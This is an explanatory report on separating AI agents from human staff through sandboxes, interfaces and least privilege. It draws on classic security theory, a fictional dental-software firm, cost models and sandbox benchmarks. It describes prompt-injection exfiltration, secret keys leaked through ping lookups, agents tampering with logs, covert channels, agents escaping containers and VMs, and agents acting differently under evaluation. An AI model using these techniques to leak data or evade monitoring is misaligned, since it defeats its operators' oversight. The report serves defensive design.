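# Separating AI-only and human-only zones in software and organizations

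## What it means to separate AI work from human work

An AI agent is an AI model that pursues a task over many steps by using tools, such as a shell (a window for typing commands to a computer), a web browser or a company's own software. While a chatbot answers and then waits for the next message, an agent asked to repair a program may read the code, run it, look up the error message online, change a file and test the result without a person choosing the steps. Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) write in *Infrastructure for AI Agents* that agents, unlike ordinary software, can adapt to instructions that leave much unsaid.

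An organization that uses agents must decide where they work. It can keep them in a separate environment and pass requests and results through a few controlled points, or it can interleave them with its employees, letting both work in the same systems, accounts and conversations. Official advice and current practice already differ on this. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), issued jointly by six national cyber agencies, tells organizations never to grant agents broad or unrestricted access, and to use them only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. *How we contain Claude across products*, from the AI company Anthropic, reports that its model Claude now routinely has enough access to take down an internal service. Anthropic's engineers would have refused that access a year earlier, and they say developers get more done because of it. Mistakes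 can also affect outsiders, as when OpenAI agents in a July 2026 security test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

Tidewell, an invented company, sells appointment software to dental clinics and uses AI agents to fix bugs. It must decide how the agents may use four systems: the code repository, which stores the program and the history of every change; the customer database, which holds patients' names and appointments; the chat system, where engineers and support staff talk; and the release process, the steps that deliver new code to clinics. The current bug is that some patients have been getting reminders an hour late since the clocks changed. This happens because the new code misreads the time zone format in old customer records. Only one member of the support staff has noticed the format problem, and they mentioned it in chat.

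### The five boundaries of a zone

A zone is a set of computers, data, accounts and communication channels that share one rule about who or what may act there. An interface is a controlled point where requests, files or results pass between zones and the organization can check and log them. Both ideas are older than AI agents. *How to Define Zones and Conduits*, from the International Society of Automation (ISA), defines a zone as a group of digital assets with the same security requirements, and dates the concept to well before 2007. Under the society's standard for industrial control systems, ISA (2020), engineers divide a system into zones joined by "conduits", then assess the risk and set a target security level for each.

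With agents, a zone has five boundaries, and an organization can draw each of them in a different place.

The boundary around **computers** determines where the agent's commands run. Tidewell could use a sandbox, a restricted environment in which a program has limited access to files, the network and other programs. *Sandbox*, a glossary entry from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), gives the familiar example of a Java applet, which usually could not access the file system or the network. A virtual machine (VM) isolates the agent more, because it is a simulated computer with its own operating system, separate from the host computer.

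The **data** boundary covers what an agent can read and what it can change. Reading exposes an agent to prompt injection, in which someone plants text that makes the agent follow their instructions. Anyone who can send Tidewell a support ticket can put such text in front of an agent. Combining data is a subtler problem. In the NIST concept paper *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) ask how to rate the sensitivity of data that an agent has combined, and whether the person who made the request may see the result.

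**Accounts** determine under whose name the agent acts. A credential is a password, key or token that lets its holder act in a system, and it often works from any machine. So a Tidewell agent can run on its own VM and still sign in with an engineer's password. The VM remains isolated, but the database treats the agent as the engineer. NIST's *Back to the Future* says that giving agents personal and work credentials has quickly become common. It warns that an agent running under a local user account can impersonate the user and act with the user's broad access. The audit trail, which should show a reviewer who or what did each action and when, also becomes unreliable because the agent's work appears under the engineer's name. Conversely, agents can have their own accounts but share a system with staff. Microsoft's documentation for its office software describes agents that have their own user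 ID, mailbox and file storage in the same directory as the staff. The directory marks them as agents, and they cannot hold passwords.

The **communication** boundary limits whom an agent can exchange messages with. Egress controls, the usual tool for external communication, limit which outside addresses or services a program can contact. Internal chat is harder to control. After a security exercise at Anthropic, staff shared a working malicious prompt in the company's chat system to discuss it, and someone pointed out that some internal agents read that chat. Chan and colleagues propose "agent channels", which would keep agents' traffic with an online service separate from all other traffic.

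**Authority to act** is separate from access. An agent may be able to reach the release system without having permission to release anything. The standard principle is least privilege, which means giving each program or person only the access its task needs. Booth and colleagues ask how to apply this to an agent whose necessary actions are hard to predict, but they don't answer the question. The Australian Cyber Security Centre describes a scenario in which an agent's permissions are too broad. The agent installs security patches and can write almost anywhere on company devices. An insider asks it to apply a patch and also clean up the firewall logs. The agent deletes the logs because its permissions allow that even when the request comes from someone outside the privileged IT group.

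One remedy is privilege separation, which splits a system so that the part exposed to attack has few permissions and must request privileged actions from a small trusted part. At Tidewell, the agent that reads customers' tickets could write code, while a small program that doesn't read them would control whether a release can start.

Together, the five boundaries determine the blast radius, the most damage a failure could do given what the failing part can reach. Engineers at Microsoft arrived at a similar division while rebuilding an agent that investigates faults in cloud services. Several kinds of staff shared the agent, and whether it could do a task depended on who was asking, what authority that person had, what the agent's environment could reach, and where the credentials were stored while it ran.

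### Why a useful zone is never sealed

*Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) explains why closing every boundary fails, even if every boundary carries some risk. The paper looks beyond single companies to markets in which AI agents trade with one another, which it calls sandbox economies. It defines a sandbox's permeability as the extent to which developments inside and outside it can influence each other. Agents in such a market must at some point deal with people and ordinary businesses, so "a fully impermeable sandbox would be useless".

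The same argument applies to Tidewell. An agent needs bug reports to know what to fix, and its fixes must leave the sandbox to help any clinic. Useful work therefore requires some crossing in each direction. The outward risks are leaked patient records and faulty code, while the inward risks are planted instructions and wrong information. A company can restrict one direction more tightly than the other.

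Tomašev and colleagues also hold that guardrails can turn a permeable sandbox into a relatively impermeable one, so permeability is a matter of degree and depends on design. They argue that no single actor controls permeability in a whole economy. This applies less well to a company such as Tidewell, where administrators can close a connection on their own authority. But every employee who lends an agent a password opens a crossing that the administrators may not know about, so even a company's boundary can be more permeable than its diagram shows.

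### From a sealed environment to an AI colleague

Four arrangements cover most of the range. Tidewell's systems might look like this under each:

| Arrangement | Code repository | Customer database | Chat system | Release process |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sealed environment | A copy, taken at the start | Made-up records only | No access | An engineer carries the fix out and releases it |
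| Separate environment with checked interfaces | Agent writes to its own branch; an engineer reviews | A query service returns records without names | Agent posts results to one channel | Tests run automatically; an engineer starts the release |
| Shared workspace with approval prompts | Agent edits the engineer's working copy | Agent uses the engineer's login and asks before each query | Agent reads as the engineer and asks before posting | Agent asks the engineer, then releases |
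| Agent as colleague | Agent has its own account | Agent has its own account with reading rights | Agent is a member of the team's channels | Agent releases small fixes; a supervisor reviews them |

Suppose someone has planted text in one of the tickets about late reminders, instructing any agent that reads it to send the patient list to an outside address.

In the sealed environment, the agent never receives the planted ticket or the chat message about old records, and the made-up records all use the new format, so the agent may well find nothing wrong. The code-running feature of claude.ai, Anthropic's chat product, is fairly close to this pattern. Claude runs commands on Anthropic's servers, in a temporary environment with no access to the user's own files. Anthropic says the potential damage is minimal and acknowledges that what Claude can do there is also limited.

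Checked interfaces let the agent query live records and find the old time-zone format itself. It can also read the planted text, but it has no patient names to send and no route to the outside address. GitHub, which hosts code repositories, offers a similarly designed coding agent that works in a temporary, firewalled environment. Microsoft's *Agent execution limits and protections* explains that this agent can reach only the repository it is working on. It leaves its changes on a separate branch, a parallel version of the code, where a person can review them, ask for revisions or discard them.

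In the shared workspace, the agent runs on an engineer's laptop with access to the engineer's files and logins, so it can find the support worker's message because the engineer can. A prompt appears before the patient list goes anywhere, and the protection now depends on the engineer reading it. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, originally worked in a similar way. It read files freely but asked before writing to a file, running a shell command or using the network. Users approved about 93% of the requests. Anthropic connects this figure with approval fatigue, in which people pay less attention because they have to approve so many actions. The percentage alone does not establish fatigue, since most of the requests may have deserved approval. Establishing it would require knowing how often users approved requests they should have refused. Microsoft's engineers also observe that if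 every meaningful action needs approval, a person is still operating the system one click at a time.

An agent that works as a colleague reads the chat message soon after the support worker writes it, asks a follow-up question and releases a fix the same afternoon. It reads the planted ticket just as easily, and its account can reach the patient list. The bank BNY has partly adopted this arrangement. Axios' *This Wall Street bank has over 100 "digital employees"* (2025) describes AI systems with logins, email addresses and human managers. The chief executive, Robin Vince, said that one "can essentially operate as a human would inside the environment". By 2026 there were nearly 140, according to *The making of a frontier firm* by Microsoft, one of the bank's suppliers. Yet the first of them to work on payments only checks the address and country code on a cross-border payment and submits the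 correction to a person for review. BNY gives its agents accounts like a colleague's but tightly limits what they may do.

### Four standards and seven kinds of evidence

These arrangements can be compared on containment, auditability, capability and realism. Containment is how well an arrangement keeps a failure from spreading. Auditability is whether a reviewer can later establish who or what took each action. Capability is how much useful work the agent gets done. Realism is whether an agent's behavior in a given environment, usually a test, predicts its behavior in ordinary use.

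A gain on one standard can be a loss on another. When Anthropic put an agent for office work inside a VM, containment improved but auditability fell, because customers' security software could no longer monitor what happened there. A separate account doesn't guarantee a usable audit trail either. In another scenario from the Australian Cyber Security Centre, an attacker takes over a minor tool used by a purchasing agent, then changes contracts and approves payments through the agent. The logs look legitimate because the actions came from the agent's trusted account. On realism, the same agencies caution that agents may change their behavior during an evaluation and that existing tests only partly capture the conditions of deployment.

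Seven kinds of evidence bear on the choice, and each is strong on different standards. Security theory can identify the paths by which harm could cross a boundary, whatever program is behind it. Tidewell cannot use it to estimate how often an agent would take such a path, or how many bugs would go unfixed if the company closed it. Researchers can measure those rates in laboratory tests by giving the same agent the same tasks with and without a barrier and counting both the escapes and the finished work, though such tests are weak on realism.

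Deployed designs show what engineers could build and what users would tolerate, including unplanned problems such as the blinded monitoring software. Most descriptions come from the companies that sell the products, and few compare the design with the one the company rejected. Studies of people and agents sharing work provide the most direct evidence about capability, but they seldom include an attacker. They can measure whether a mixed team produces more or better work than people or agents alone.

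Incident reports prove that a failure can happen outside the laboratory, and a good one describes each step that led to it. They are of little use for estimating how often failures happen, because nobody publishes a report on the thousands of runs in which nothing went wrong. Replay experiments partly fill that gap. Investigators put an agent back into a recorded situation, change one detail, such as whether the target appears to be real, and see whether the agent's behavior changes. This makes replay experiments the most direct check on realism. Written rules, from company policies to government guidance, specify who must answer for an agent's actions and what records an organization has to keep. The other kinds of evidence are needed to determine whether anyone follows those rules and whether they prevent harm.

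## What security theory says about separation

Most of the theory of separation dates from the 1970s and 1980s, when many people shared one large computer and its operators had to keep each person's programs out of everyone else's files. Much of it assumes the program inside the boundary is hostile, so it applies well to AI agents despite its age. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), by security researchers from Google, Nvidia and several universities, restates the approach for agents. Just as an operating system doesn't rely on programs to behave well, a company should treat the model inside an agent as untrusted and enforce its rules from outside the model. A well-behaved model leaves less for the defenses to block, but they have to work even when the model misbehaves.

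### Checking every request in one place

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) lists eight design principles for protecting stored information. It presents them as warnings rather than absolute rules. Nobody knew how to build a large system without flaws, but following the principles made flaws rarer and less serious.

The best-known principle is least privilege. It limits the damage from an accident, and it shortens an investigation because there are fewer programs to audit when someone misuses a privilege. If only one small program at Tidewell can release code, anyone investigating a bad release can go straight to that program and whoever called it.

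Complete mediation requires a check on every access to every object. Saltzer and Schroeder concluded that a system therefore needs a foolproof way to identify the source of each request, and that its designers should be wary of saving time by remembering the result of an earlier check, because authority can change in between. An engineer who gives an agent standing approval to skip permission prompts is relying on an earlier check in this way. Suppose the engineer approves database queries on Monday, and on Tuesday a clinic leaves Tidewell and withdraws permission to use its records. Unless someone updates the approval, the agent can still read those records on Wednesday.

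Under the principle of fail-safe defaults, the check refuses anything that no rule permits. If an administrator leaves a needed address off a list of allowed ones, work stops and somebody complains, but forgetting to block a dangerous address causes no trouble in normal use, so the gap stays open. Economy of mechanism means keeping the design small and simple, for a similar reason. Ordinary use rarely touches the improper paths, so only close inspection will find them, and people can inspect only so much code. Both principles favor a narrow interface. Tidewell would do better with a service that answers a few kinds of question about customer records than with a full database login and a list of forbidden queries.

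The same design also gives a better audit trail. To decide on a request, the interface must already identify who sent it, what they asked for and which rule applies, so recording these details takes little extra work. With shared access, a reviewer reconstructing the fix for the late reminders would have to search the database log, the repository, the chat archive and the release system, where everything appears under the engineer's name. A script that the agent wrote may have changed files without leaving an entry in any of them. With a single interface, the reviewer gets one ordered list: the agent asked for forty records without names, the service returned them, the agent submitted a change, the tests passed and an engineer started the release.

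*Kairos* (2026) describes a monitor for agents that works this way. The agent's model, tools, memory and any processes it starts all sit inside one boundary, and every effect on the outside has to cross one of a few channels, such as files and the network. The monitor can work without identifying whether a tool or a script caused an effect. The sequence of effects is the record of what the agent did, and it is complete only if there is no other channel to the outside, which *Kairos* lists as an assumption. The record also covers only crossings, so a reviewer who wants to know why the agent changed the reminder code needs a second log from inside the zone. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) goes further and proposes mediating every step of the agent's reasoning loop. That gives more chances to catch a mistake, but someone then has to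 inspect a larger checking system.

A log also has to survive the failure it records. Saltzer and Schroeder discussed "compromise recording", the idea that a reliable record of a break-in can sometimes stand in for preventing it. They compared it to an unbreakable padlock on a flimsy file cabinet. A thief can get at the papers, but the next user will see the damage. They thought the idea applied poorly to computers, where a clever attacker can undo both the damage and the record of it.

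Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, found this weakness in current agents. They tested OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent that runs on its user's own computer, and three similar systems. For each attack, they restored a clean virtual machine and watched the agent's actions from inside the operating system rather than relying on its replies. In one test, someone who could only send the agent messages managed to tamper with its log files on three of the four systems within three attempts. Tidewell could avoid this by storing the log on the far side of the interface, where an agent can cause new entries but can't edit old ones.

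Least privilege is harder to apply to agents. A phone app does a fixed job, so its developer can list the permissions it needs. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) points out that a language model has no fixed program, because it can perform many functions depending on what someone asks. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* calls for permissions that change with the task, but leaves open how to translate a plain-language request into a formal policy and how to verify that the policy matches what the user meant. A zone is a cruder substitute. Tidewell can't say in advance exactly what the agent will need, so it limits what the zone contains.

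### Signals through shared resources

Even a complete set of checks doesn't stop every leak. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) asked how to let a program work on confidential data while preventing it from passing the data to anyone except its caller. In his setting, a customer runs a service program owned by someone else. The customer gives the service only the data it needs, and the operating system blocks access to everything else, but the service can still leak what it has received. Such a leak usually leaves no sign, whereas a service that does its job badly at least produces wrong outputs.

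Some leaks use storage, such as a file that the service writes and its owner reads later. Others use a legitimate output, such as the bill. The service's owner must get a copy of it, so the service can encode data in the amounts charged. Lampson uses the term "covert channel" for things that nobody intended to carry information, such as the service's effect on the computer's speed.

Two programs on the same computer that have no permission to exchange messages can still communicate if both may add entries to a shared table, for example one with room for 100. Once a second, the first program fills the table to send a 1 or leaves a space to send a 0. The second program then tries to add an entry. It reads a refusal as 1 and a success as 0, and removes any entry it added. The letter A, which is 01000001 in the usual computer code, takes eight seconds to send. Neither program breaks a rule, and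 a log would show only ordinary use of the table. *Multics Technical Bulletin 696*, a note on the early time-sharing system Multics, gives filling a shared resource as the classic case of this kind of signalling.

Lampson described a version that needs no common clock. Some systems don't let one program write to a file while another is reading it, so an open file can stand for a 1 and a closed file for a 0. Three files are enough to send any message. One carries the current bit, another signals that the bit is ready, and the third that the receiver has it. The sending program needs only permission to read the files.

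How much a slow channel matters depends on the size of the secret. At one bit a second, a list of 50,000 patient names averaging 15 letters would take about ten weeks to leak, while a 256-bit key to the database that holds them would take a little over four minutes.

Lampson's simplest remedy was total isolation, in which the confined program calls no other program, but he called it "quite impractical". He proposed instead that the caller determine everything the program puts into its legitimate and covert channels. The caller would work out the bill in advance, as with a purchase order, and the operating system would slow the program down or add spurious disk activity so that its running time revealed nothing. Because this could be inefficient, he also suggested limiting how much information a covert channel can carry. According to lecture slides from Purdue University, Steven Lipner concluded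 in a 1975 reply that designers could close the storage and legitimate channels with little loss of efficiency, but that closing the covert ones seemed to carry an unreasonable performance penalty.

An agent can also leak data through a more ordinary command. Claude Code used to ask for approval before running many shell commands that could send data to unknown addresses, but it let `ping` run without asking. `ping` tests whether another computer responds, and if it is given a name instead of a numeric address, the machine first looks the name up through the internet's directory servers. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* recounts how text hidden in a code file could make the agent read secret keys and put them into the name, so that the lookup sent them to the attacker's server. The paper analyzes ten other attacks on agents, and all eleven involve a failure to control where information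 flows.

*A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem* (2026) extends Lampson's question from specified programs to agents whose strategic behavior comes from training. This makes inspection harder. An auditor with the source code has some chance of finding a leak that a programmer wrote into an ordinary service. Nobody can determine a model's behavior by reading its internal numbers in the same way, and two agents might settle on a signal that no programmer wrote.

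Sharing is the common element, and Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of "least common mechanism" is to minimize what several users share and depend on. The agents in the Hugging Face incident also got around their isolation through shared infrastructure. For Tidewell, withholding data is safer than policing messages, because an agent can't leak names it never received. An agent's fix has to leave the zone, and the agent could hide a few names in the spacing or variable names of good code.

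### How OpenSSH split its privileges

*Preventing Privilege Escalation* (Provos, Friedl and Honeyman, 2003) applies these principles to working software through privilege separation. Its example is OpenSSH, a program for logging in securely to a remote computer. The OpenSSH server needs superuser rights, which give full control of a Unix computer, to check passwords, use the key that proves the computer's identity and open terminals for users. It also has to interpret whatever a stranger sends over the network. In the older design, the same process did both jobs, so a programming error could let a stranger take control of the whole computer.

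The new design divides each connection between a monitor, which keeps the superuser's rights, and a worker, which has none.

1. When a connection arrives, the server starts a monitor and the monitor starts a worker. The worker takes on an otherwise unused user identity, and the only part of the file system it can see is an empty folder where it can't create files.
2. The worker handles all the network traffic. The monitor has a table of the requests it will accept at each stage. At first the worker may ask only for the numbers it needs to set up encryption and for a signature, each of them once.
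3. The signature proves the computer's identity. The worker sends a short digest of the exchange, and the monitor signs it and returns the result. The signing key stays with the monitor.
4. After that, the worker may ask only whether a user name is valid. It can then pass on a password or another proof of identity, and the monitor decides whether to accept it.
5. If the login succeeds, the worker hands over the state of the connection, including encryption keys and half-processed data, and exits. The monitor starts a new worker with that user's rights and no others.
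6. The new worker can still request a few privileged operations, such as renewing the encryption keys or opening a terminal. For a terminal, the monitor opens it and passes the worker access to that one item.

If the worker makes a request that the current table doesn't allow, the monitor shuts down.

After the split, about two thirds of the code ran without special rights. Provos and colleagues estimated that two thirds of future errors would therefore give an attacker no extra power, though this assumes that errors are spread evenly through the code. Five known vulnerabilities provide better evidence. Provos and colleagues concluded that the split would have contained all five, including one in a data-compression library that no audit of OpenSSH's own code could have found. They hadn't known about some of these vulnerabilities when they wrote the software. The split required changing about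 950 of 44,000 existing lines and adding about 3,000. A login with compression took 0.777 seconds instead of 0.775. OpenSSH's documentation now describes privilege separation as mandatory.

Provos and colleagues discuss several limits of the design. An attacker who controls the worker can still use up the computer's resources or open connections to other machines on the local network. The attacker can also send malformed requests in the hope of finding an error in the monitor, and the design therefore keeps the number of valid requests small and the checks strict.

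Tidewell's release plan has the same structure, with the ticket-reading agent as the worker and the release program as the monitor. Many current agents lack even this separation. In all four systems that Pirch and colleagues examined, the code that controls file access runs at the same privilege level as the code that processes incoming text.

The analogy is weaker for fixing a bug because, unlike an SSH login, it has no fixed order. The fixed order of a login lets the monitor determine which requests make sense next. Tidewell's release program can check that the tests passed and that an engineer approved the change, but it can't determine from the sequence of requests whether the change is good.

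### Harm through permitted actions

One way to catch a bad change is to require a second party to approve it. Saltzer and Schroeder called this "separation of privilege". It works like a lock with two keys, held by different people or programs so that no single accident or deception is enough to open it. Despite the similar name, it is different from privilege separation.

Businesses have a similar rule, separation of duty, which David Clark and David Wilson made central to computer security in *A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies* (1987). Military security was mostly about keeping secrets, while companies worried more about fraud and error in their records. A company therefore has one employee place an order, another record the delivery and a third authorize payment, so that stealing through a false order takes more than one dishonest person. The rule can also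 apply to each item separately. A clerk may prepare some payment vouchers and issue checks for others, but may never do both for the same voucher.

Tidewell could let any agent review code except the agent that wrote it. The writer and reviewer would need separate accounts, and they would also have to be unlikely to make the same mistake. Two copies of the same model may well make the same mistake if both read a ticket planted by an attacker, so a person or a fixed test program is a better second check.

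Permitted actions can cause harm even when nobody involved is dishonest. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells what Hardy calls a nearly true story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Its customers used a compiler, a program that turns a programmer's code into something a computer can run. Tymshare gave the compiler permission to write files in the compiler's own folder so that it could record usage statistics. Customers could also name a file where the compiler should put debugging information. The billing records were in the same folder, and one customer gave the name of the billing file. The operating system allowed the compiler to write there because it had permission to, and the debugging output replaced the billing records.

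The system had complete mediation, at least for that request, and the check passed. According to Hardy, the problem arose because the compiler had authority from two sources, the customer and Tymshare, and had no way to specify which it was using. A list of forbidden file names wouldn't have helped much, because there were other sensitive files and someone would have had to keep the list up to date. The compiler's code was correct when its programmers wrote it, but became wrong when Tymshare gave the compiler the extra permission.

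Hardy's solution was the capability, an unforgeable token that both identifies a file and grants the right to use it. A customer would hand the compiler a capability for the output file instead of its name. Customers had no capability for the billing records, so they couldn't have passed one on. Rajani, Garg and Rezk later proved in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks* that capabilities and ordinary access control are fundamentally different.

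An agent with an engineer's login is in the same position as the compiler. It acts for the engineer, but it also reads tickets from anyone who can write to support. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C argues that the agent's case is worse. Programmers can repair a classical confused deputy, but he writes that a language model is "inherently confusable" because it receives instructions and data as one stream of text and has no firm way to tell them apart. Capabilities would still limit what an agent can access. But the compiler's programmers decided in advance which capability to use for each output, whereas an agent chooses as it works, and planted text can influence its choice. An agent that can read patient records and send email can email those records, even though Tidewell had a good reason to grant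 each permission.

David C favors a rule from an online exchange between the programmers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. When a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to those of that party. An agent reading a clinic's ticket could then do only what the clinic could do. The planted request for the patient list would fail, but the repair might fail too, because the time-zone fault lies in old records from many clinics, and no clinic may read another's data.

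### What a boundary is worth

A small model with invented figures shows what determines whether separation is worth its cost. Tidewell's agents do 1,000 tasks a week, and 1 task in 10,000 ends in a serious failure, or one every ten weeks on average. With shared access, a failure costs $5 million. Inside a zone, it costs $20,000 unless the boundary also fails, which happens in 1% of cases and raises the cost to the full $5 million. Separation adds $15 to the cost of each task for computing, engineers' time and slower work.

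At 0.1 failures a week, shared access has an expected cost of 0.1 × $5,000,000, or $500,000 a week. In a zone, the average failure costs 0.99 × $20,000 + 0.01 × $5,000,000, or $69,800, so failures have an expected cost of $6,980 a week. The $15 charge adds $15,000.

| Per week | Shared access | Zone, boundary fails in 1% of failures | Zone, boundary fails in 50% of failures |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
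| Cost of separation | $0 | $15,000 | $15,000 |
| Expected losses | $500,000 | $6,980 | $251,000 |
| Total | $500,000 | $21,980 | $266,000 |
| Failure rate at which the zone breaks even | | about 1 in 329,000 tasks | 1 in 166,000 tasks |

The break-even rate is the $15 divided by the amount the zone saves on an average failure, which is $4,930,200 with the good boundary. If serious failures are rarer than about 1 in 329,000 tasks, Tidewell would do better to share access and accept the occasional failure.

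Under these figures, separation is worthwhile even if the boundary often fails. At 1 failure in 10,000 tasks, the zone remains cheaper until the boundary fails in about 97% of cases. The size of the remaining loss, however, depends heavily on how often the boundary fails. Even with the good boundary, $5,000 of the $6,980 expected loss comes from the 1% of cases in which it fails, and if it fails half the time, the expected loss is 36 times as high. A company that trusts the 1% figure may also start giving its agents riskier work, which would change the other inputs.

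That 1% is the hardest input to defend. It makes some sense for accidents, because an agent that deletes the wrong files hasn't chosen them for being outside the boundary, and Tidewell could in principle estimate how often such errors get through. It makes less sense for an agent that searches for weaknesses. If each attempt to get out had an independent 1% chance of success, 69 attempts would give the agent about a 50% chance of getting out, and it can make that many in an afternoon. Real attempts also aren't independent, because they depend on whether the boundary has a flaw. Once one agent has found a flaw, others that learn of it can use it every time.

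Saltzer and Schroeder ran into a similar problem with the "work factor", their term for the effort needed to get past a defense. It is easy to calculate for a four-letter password, which has 456,976 possibilities. But attackers get past most defenses in other ways, such as by finding an error in the software, and Saltzer and Schroeder thought it very difficult to estimate how long such a search would take. A more capable model can shorten the search even if the boundary hasn't changed, so a rate measured with last year's agent may be wrong for this year's. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* therefore counts the model as a possible attacker of the sandbox and the monitor. Planning for agents that may work against their operators is the subject of a field called AI control.

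### When workers' time becomes cheap

The model treats $15 as a fixed price, but there is an economic argument that AI labor will change it. Redwood Research's *How much novel security-critical infrastructure do you need during the singularity?* observes that much of today's isolation exists because it is convenient. For example, researchers repeatedly rebuild containers, which are packaged environments that keep one project's software from interfering with another's. This wastes computing power but saves the researchers' time, and the separation also happens to improve security.

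Suppose, again with invented figures, that a rebuild costs $1 of computing and saves a worker two minutes. Those minutes are worth $3 for an engineer who costs $90 an hour, so the company rebuilds, but they are worth ten cents for an agent that costs $3 an hour. It is then cheaper to let the agents share one environment and resolve conflicts themselves. Redwood Research suggests that AI workers might end up as different users on the same server, or even as the same user. That would make it much harder to track how information passes between them. Sharing memory and processors also opens the kind of channel that Lampson described. The essay compares this to housemates who share one bathroom and learn when the others shower. Fixed hours would prevent that, but the bathroom would sometimes be empty while someone was waiting.

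Isolation would then have to justify its cost on security alone. With the earlier figures it easily does, since at 1 failure in 10,000 tasks Tidewell could spend up to $493 a task on a zone with the good boundary. At 1 failure in a million tasks the limit is $4.93, and efficiency could well determine whether isolation is worthwhile. Nobody knows the rate of rare failures well enough to say which case applies.

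Cheap AI labor could also make separation easier. An engineer who has to request access to each table separately will soon ask for access to all of them. Redwood Research notes that AI workers could put up with such fine-grained permissions at little cost, and that this might improve security. It would help more if a program answered the requests by a fixed rule, because a person who had to approve thousands a day would develop approval fatigue.

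## Laboratory tests of sandboxes and split privileges

The $15 that separation added to the cost of each Tidewell task was an invented figure that combined two effects. Isolation slows the agent's computer, and it puts some tools and data out of reach, so the agent may fail at work it could otherwise have done. Researchers have measured both effects, mostly in separate experiments. In some, they measure how well a sandbox isolates a program and how much time it adds. In others, they divide the agent itself so that the part that reads untrusted text cannot act.

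### What a sandboxed program shares with its host

The kernel is the core of the operating system and controls the computer's files, memory and devices. A program makes a system call when it needs the kernel to do something, such as open a file. An attacker who exploits a kernel bug can often bypass the rules the kernel enforces. The main types of isolation therefore differ in how much of the host's kernel a confined program can reach.

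An operating-system sandbox runs the program directly on the host's kernel, which refuses any call that the sandbox's rules forbid. For example, the Linux feature Landlock can restrict access to files and network ports, and another, seccomp, filters system calls.

A container gives a program its own view of files, processes and the network, so the program seems to have a computer to itself. But all containers on a machine share the host's kernel, so a kernel bug affects every one of them (*Tracekit Box*, 2026).

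A user-space kernel, such as gVisor, is an ordinary program that intercepts a sandboxed application's system calls and handles them itself as far as it can, making only a limited set of calls to the real kernel.

A virtual machine has its own kernel. An attacker who takes control of that kernel must still get past the virtual machine monitor, the program on the host that simulates the hardware. A microVM is a virtual machine with only a few simulated devices, so it starts faster and has less code to attack.

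*AI Code Sandboxes* (Andronchik and Lokhmakov, 2026) compared five products on one Linux server, using each product's default settings. One test ran 28 probes inside each sandbox to see whether it revealed details of the host, such as its processor model. Another checked whether a program inside could reach 14 kernel features and devices that attackers have exploited in the past.

| Product | Type of isolation | Host details leaked, out of 28 | Risky features reachable, out of 14 |
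| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| E2B | MicroVM | 0 | 7 |
| Microsandbox | MicroVM | 0 | 11 |
| Arrakis | MicroVM | 1 | 12 |
| gVisor | User-space kernel | 2 | 5 |
| Daytona | Container | 10 | 11 |

How much a sandbox leaks about its host depends closely on the type of isolation. Daytona even revealed the serial numbers of the host's disks, which would let a program recognize the same machine later. Arrakis, a microVM, did worst on reachable features, so those don't follow the type of isolation. Its default image lets an ordinary program inside the VM use the processor's virtualization functions, which the other four products block.

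These counts are hard to compare across sandbox types. A feature can be reachable without being exploitable, and in a microVM a successful exploit might give the attacker control of only the VM's own kernel. Daytona's result also depends partly on its settings, because it starts containers in a privileged mode that switches off Docker's usual system-call filter. Andronchik and Lokhmakov seem right to refuse to combine their measurements into one ranking.

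Maintenance also mattered. The developers of the underlying isolation software usually had a fix ready when they announced a vulnerability, but the products took from zero to more than 471 days to adopt newer versions. A company that picks the strongest type of isolation but runs a year-old copy loses some of that protection.

The study didn't measure speed or cover covert signals through shared hardware, attacks between customers on one machine, attacks on the management software, or attempts to exploit unpublished bugs. No agent in the study tried to escape. Other tests and real incidents have shown that capable agents can sometimes escape both containers and virtual machines.

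### What isolation adds to an hour of work

Agents often run many short commands, so a delay at every start can add up. *Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) describes an operating-system sandbox for this kind of work, built on Landlock and seccomp. Starting a trivial command in Sandlock took about 5 milliseconds longer than on the bare machine. Starting it in Docker, the most common container system, took about 44 times as long as in Sandlock. The Redis database handled about 75,000 write requests a second both with and without Sandlock, but only about 76% as many in Docker.

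Some network rules add more delay. When Sandlock had to check each message against a list of allowed hosts, a short exchange took 55 microseconds instead of 20. The extra 35 microseconds hardly matter for an agent that waits seconds for a model to answer.

Wang and Zheng also ran ten checks of whether Sandlock blocked what it should, and all passed. They didn't benchmark gVisor or a microVM, measure a full agent task, or test systematically which programming tools work inside Sandlock. They don't claim that Sandlock protects against kernel bugs, and they recommend a microVM where hostile customers share a machine.

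*Caging the Agents* (2026) reports that, in a healthcare deployment, gVisor added 2 to 5 milliseconds to each new network connection and 20% to 40% to the time for sequential file reads. A single call to the model took 500 to 3,000 milliseconds.

*Airlock* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues, 2026) tested a stronger arrangement that needs more resources. The agent runs in one virtual machine (VM), and a second VM holds the credentials, the rules and the log. Processor hardware protects each VM from the other and from the host, so an agent that takes over its own VM still can't rewrite the rules. Suitable processors weren't available, so the team approximated them on a development board.

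According to the paper's summary, file performance and small-message latency worsened by less than 15%, and network bandwidth fell by half or more. In the detailed results, the smallest messages were 12% faster than in the comparison setup, but messages of 256 kilobytes took more than twice as long. File throughput dropped by 35% when the program waited for each write to reach the disk before continuing.

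Abdollahi and colleagues then gave a real agent 12 tasks, six times each, with and without the second VM. The average time rose from 85.7 to 91.4 seconds, or 7%. Local computing took a third longer, but the agent spent most of its time waiting for the model, and Airlock doesn't affect that. The comparison agent already ran in a VM with its own sandbox, so the 7% is the slowdown from adding the second VM. The slowdown from isolation as a whole would be larger. The team didn't check whether the agent's answers were correct.

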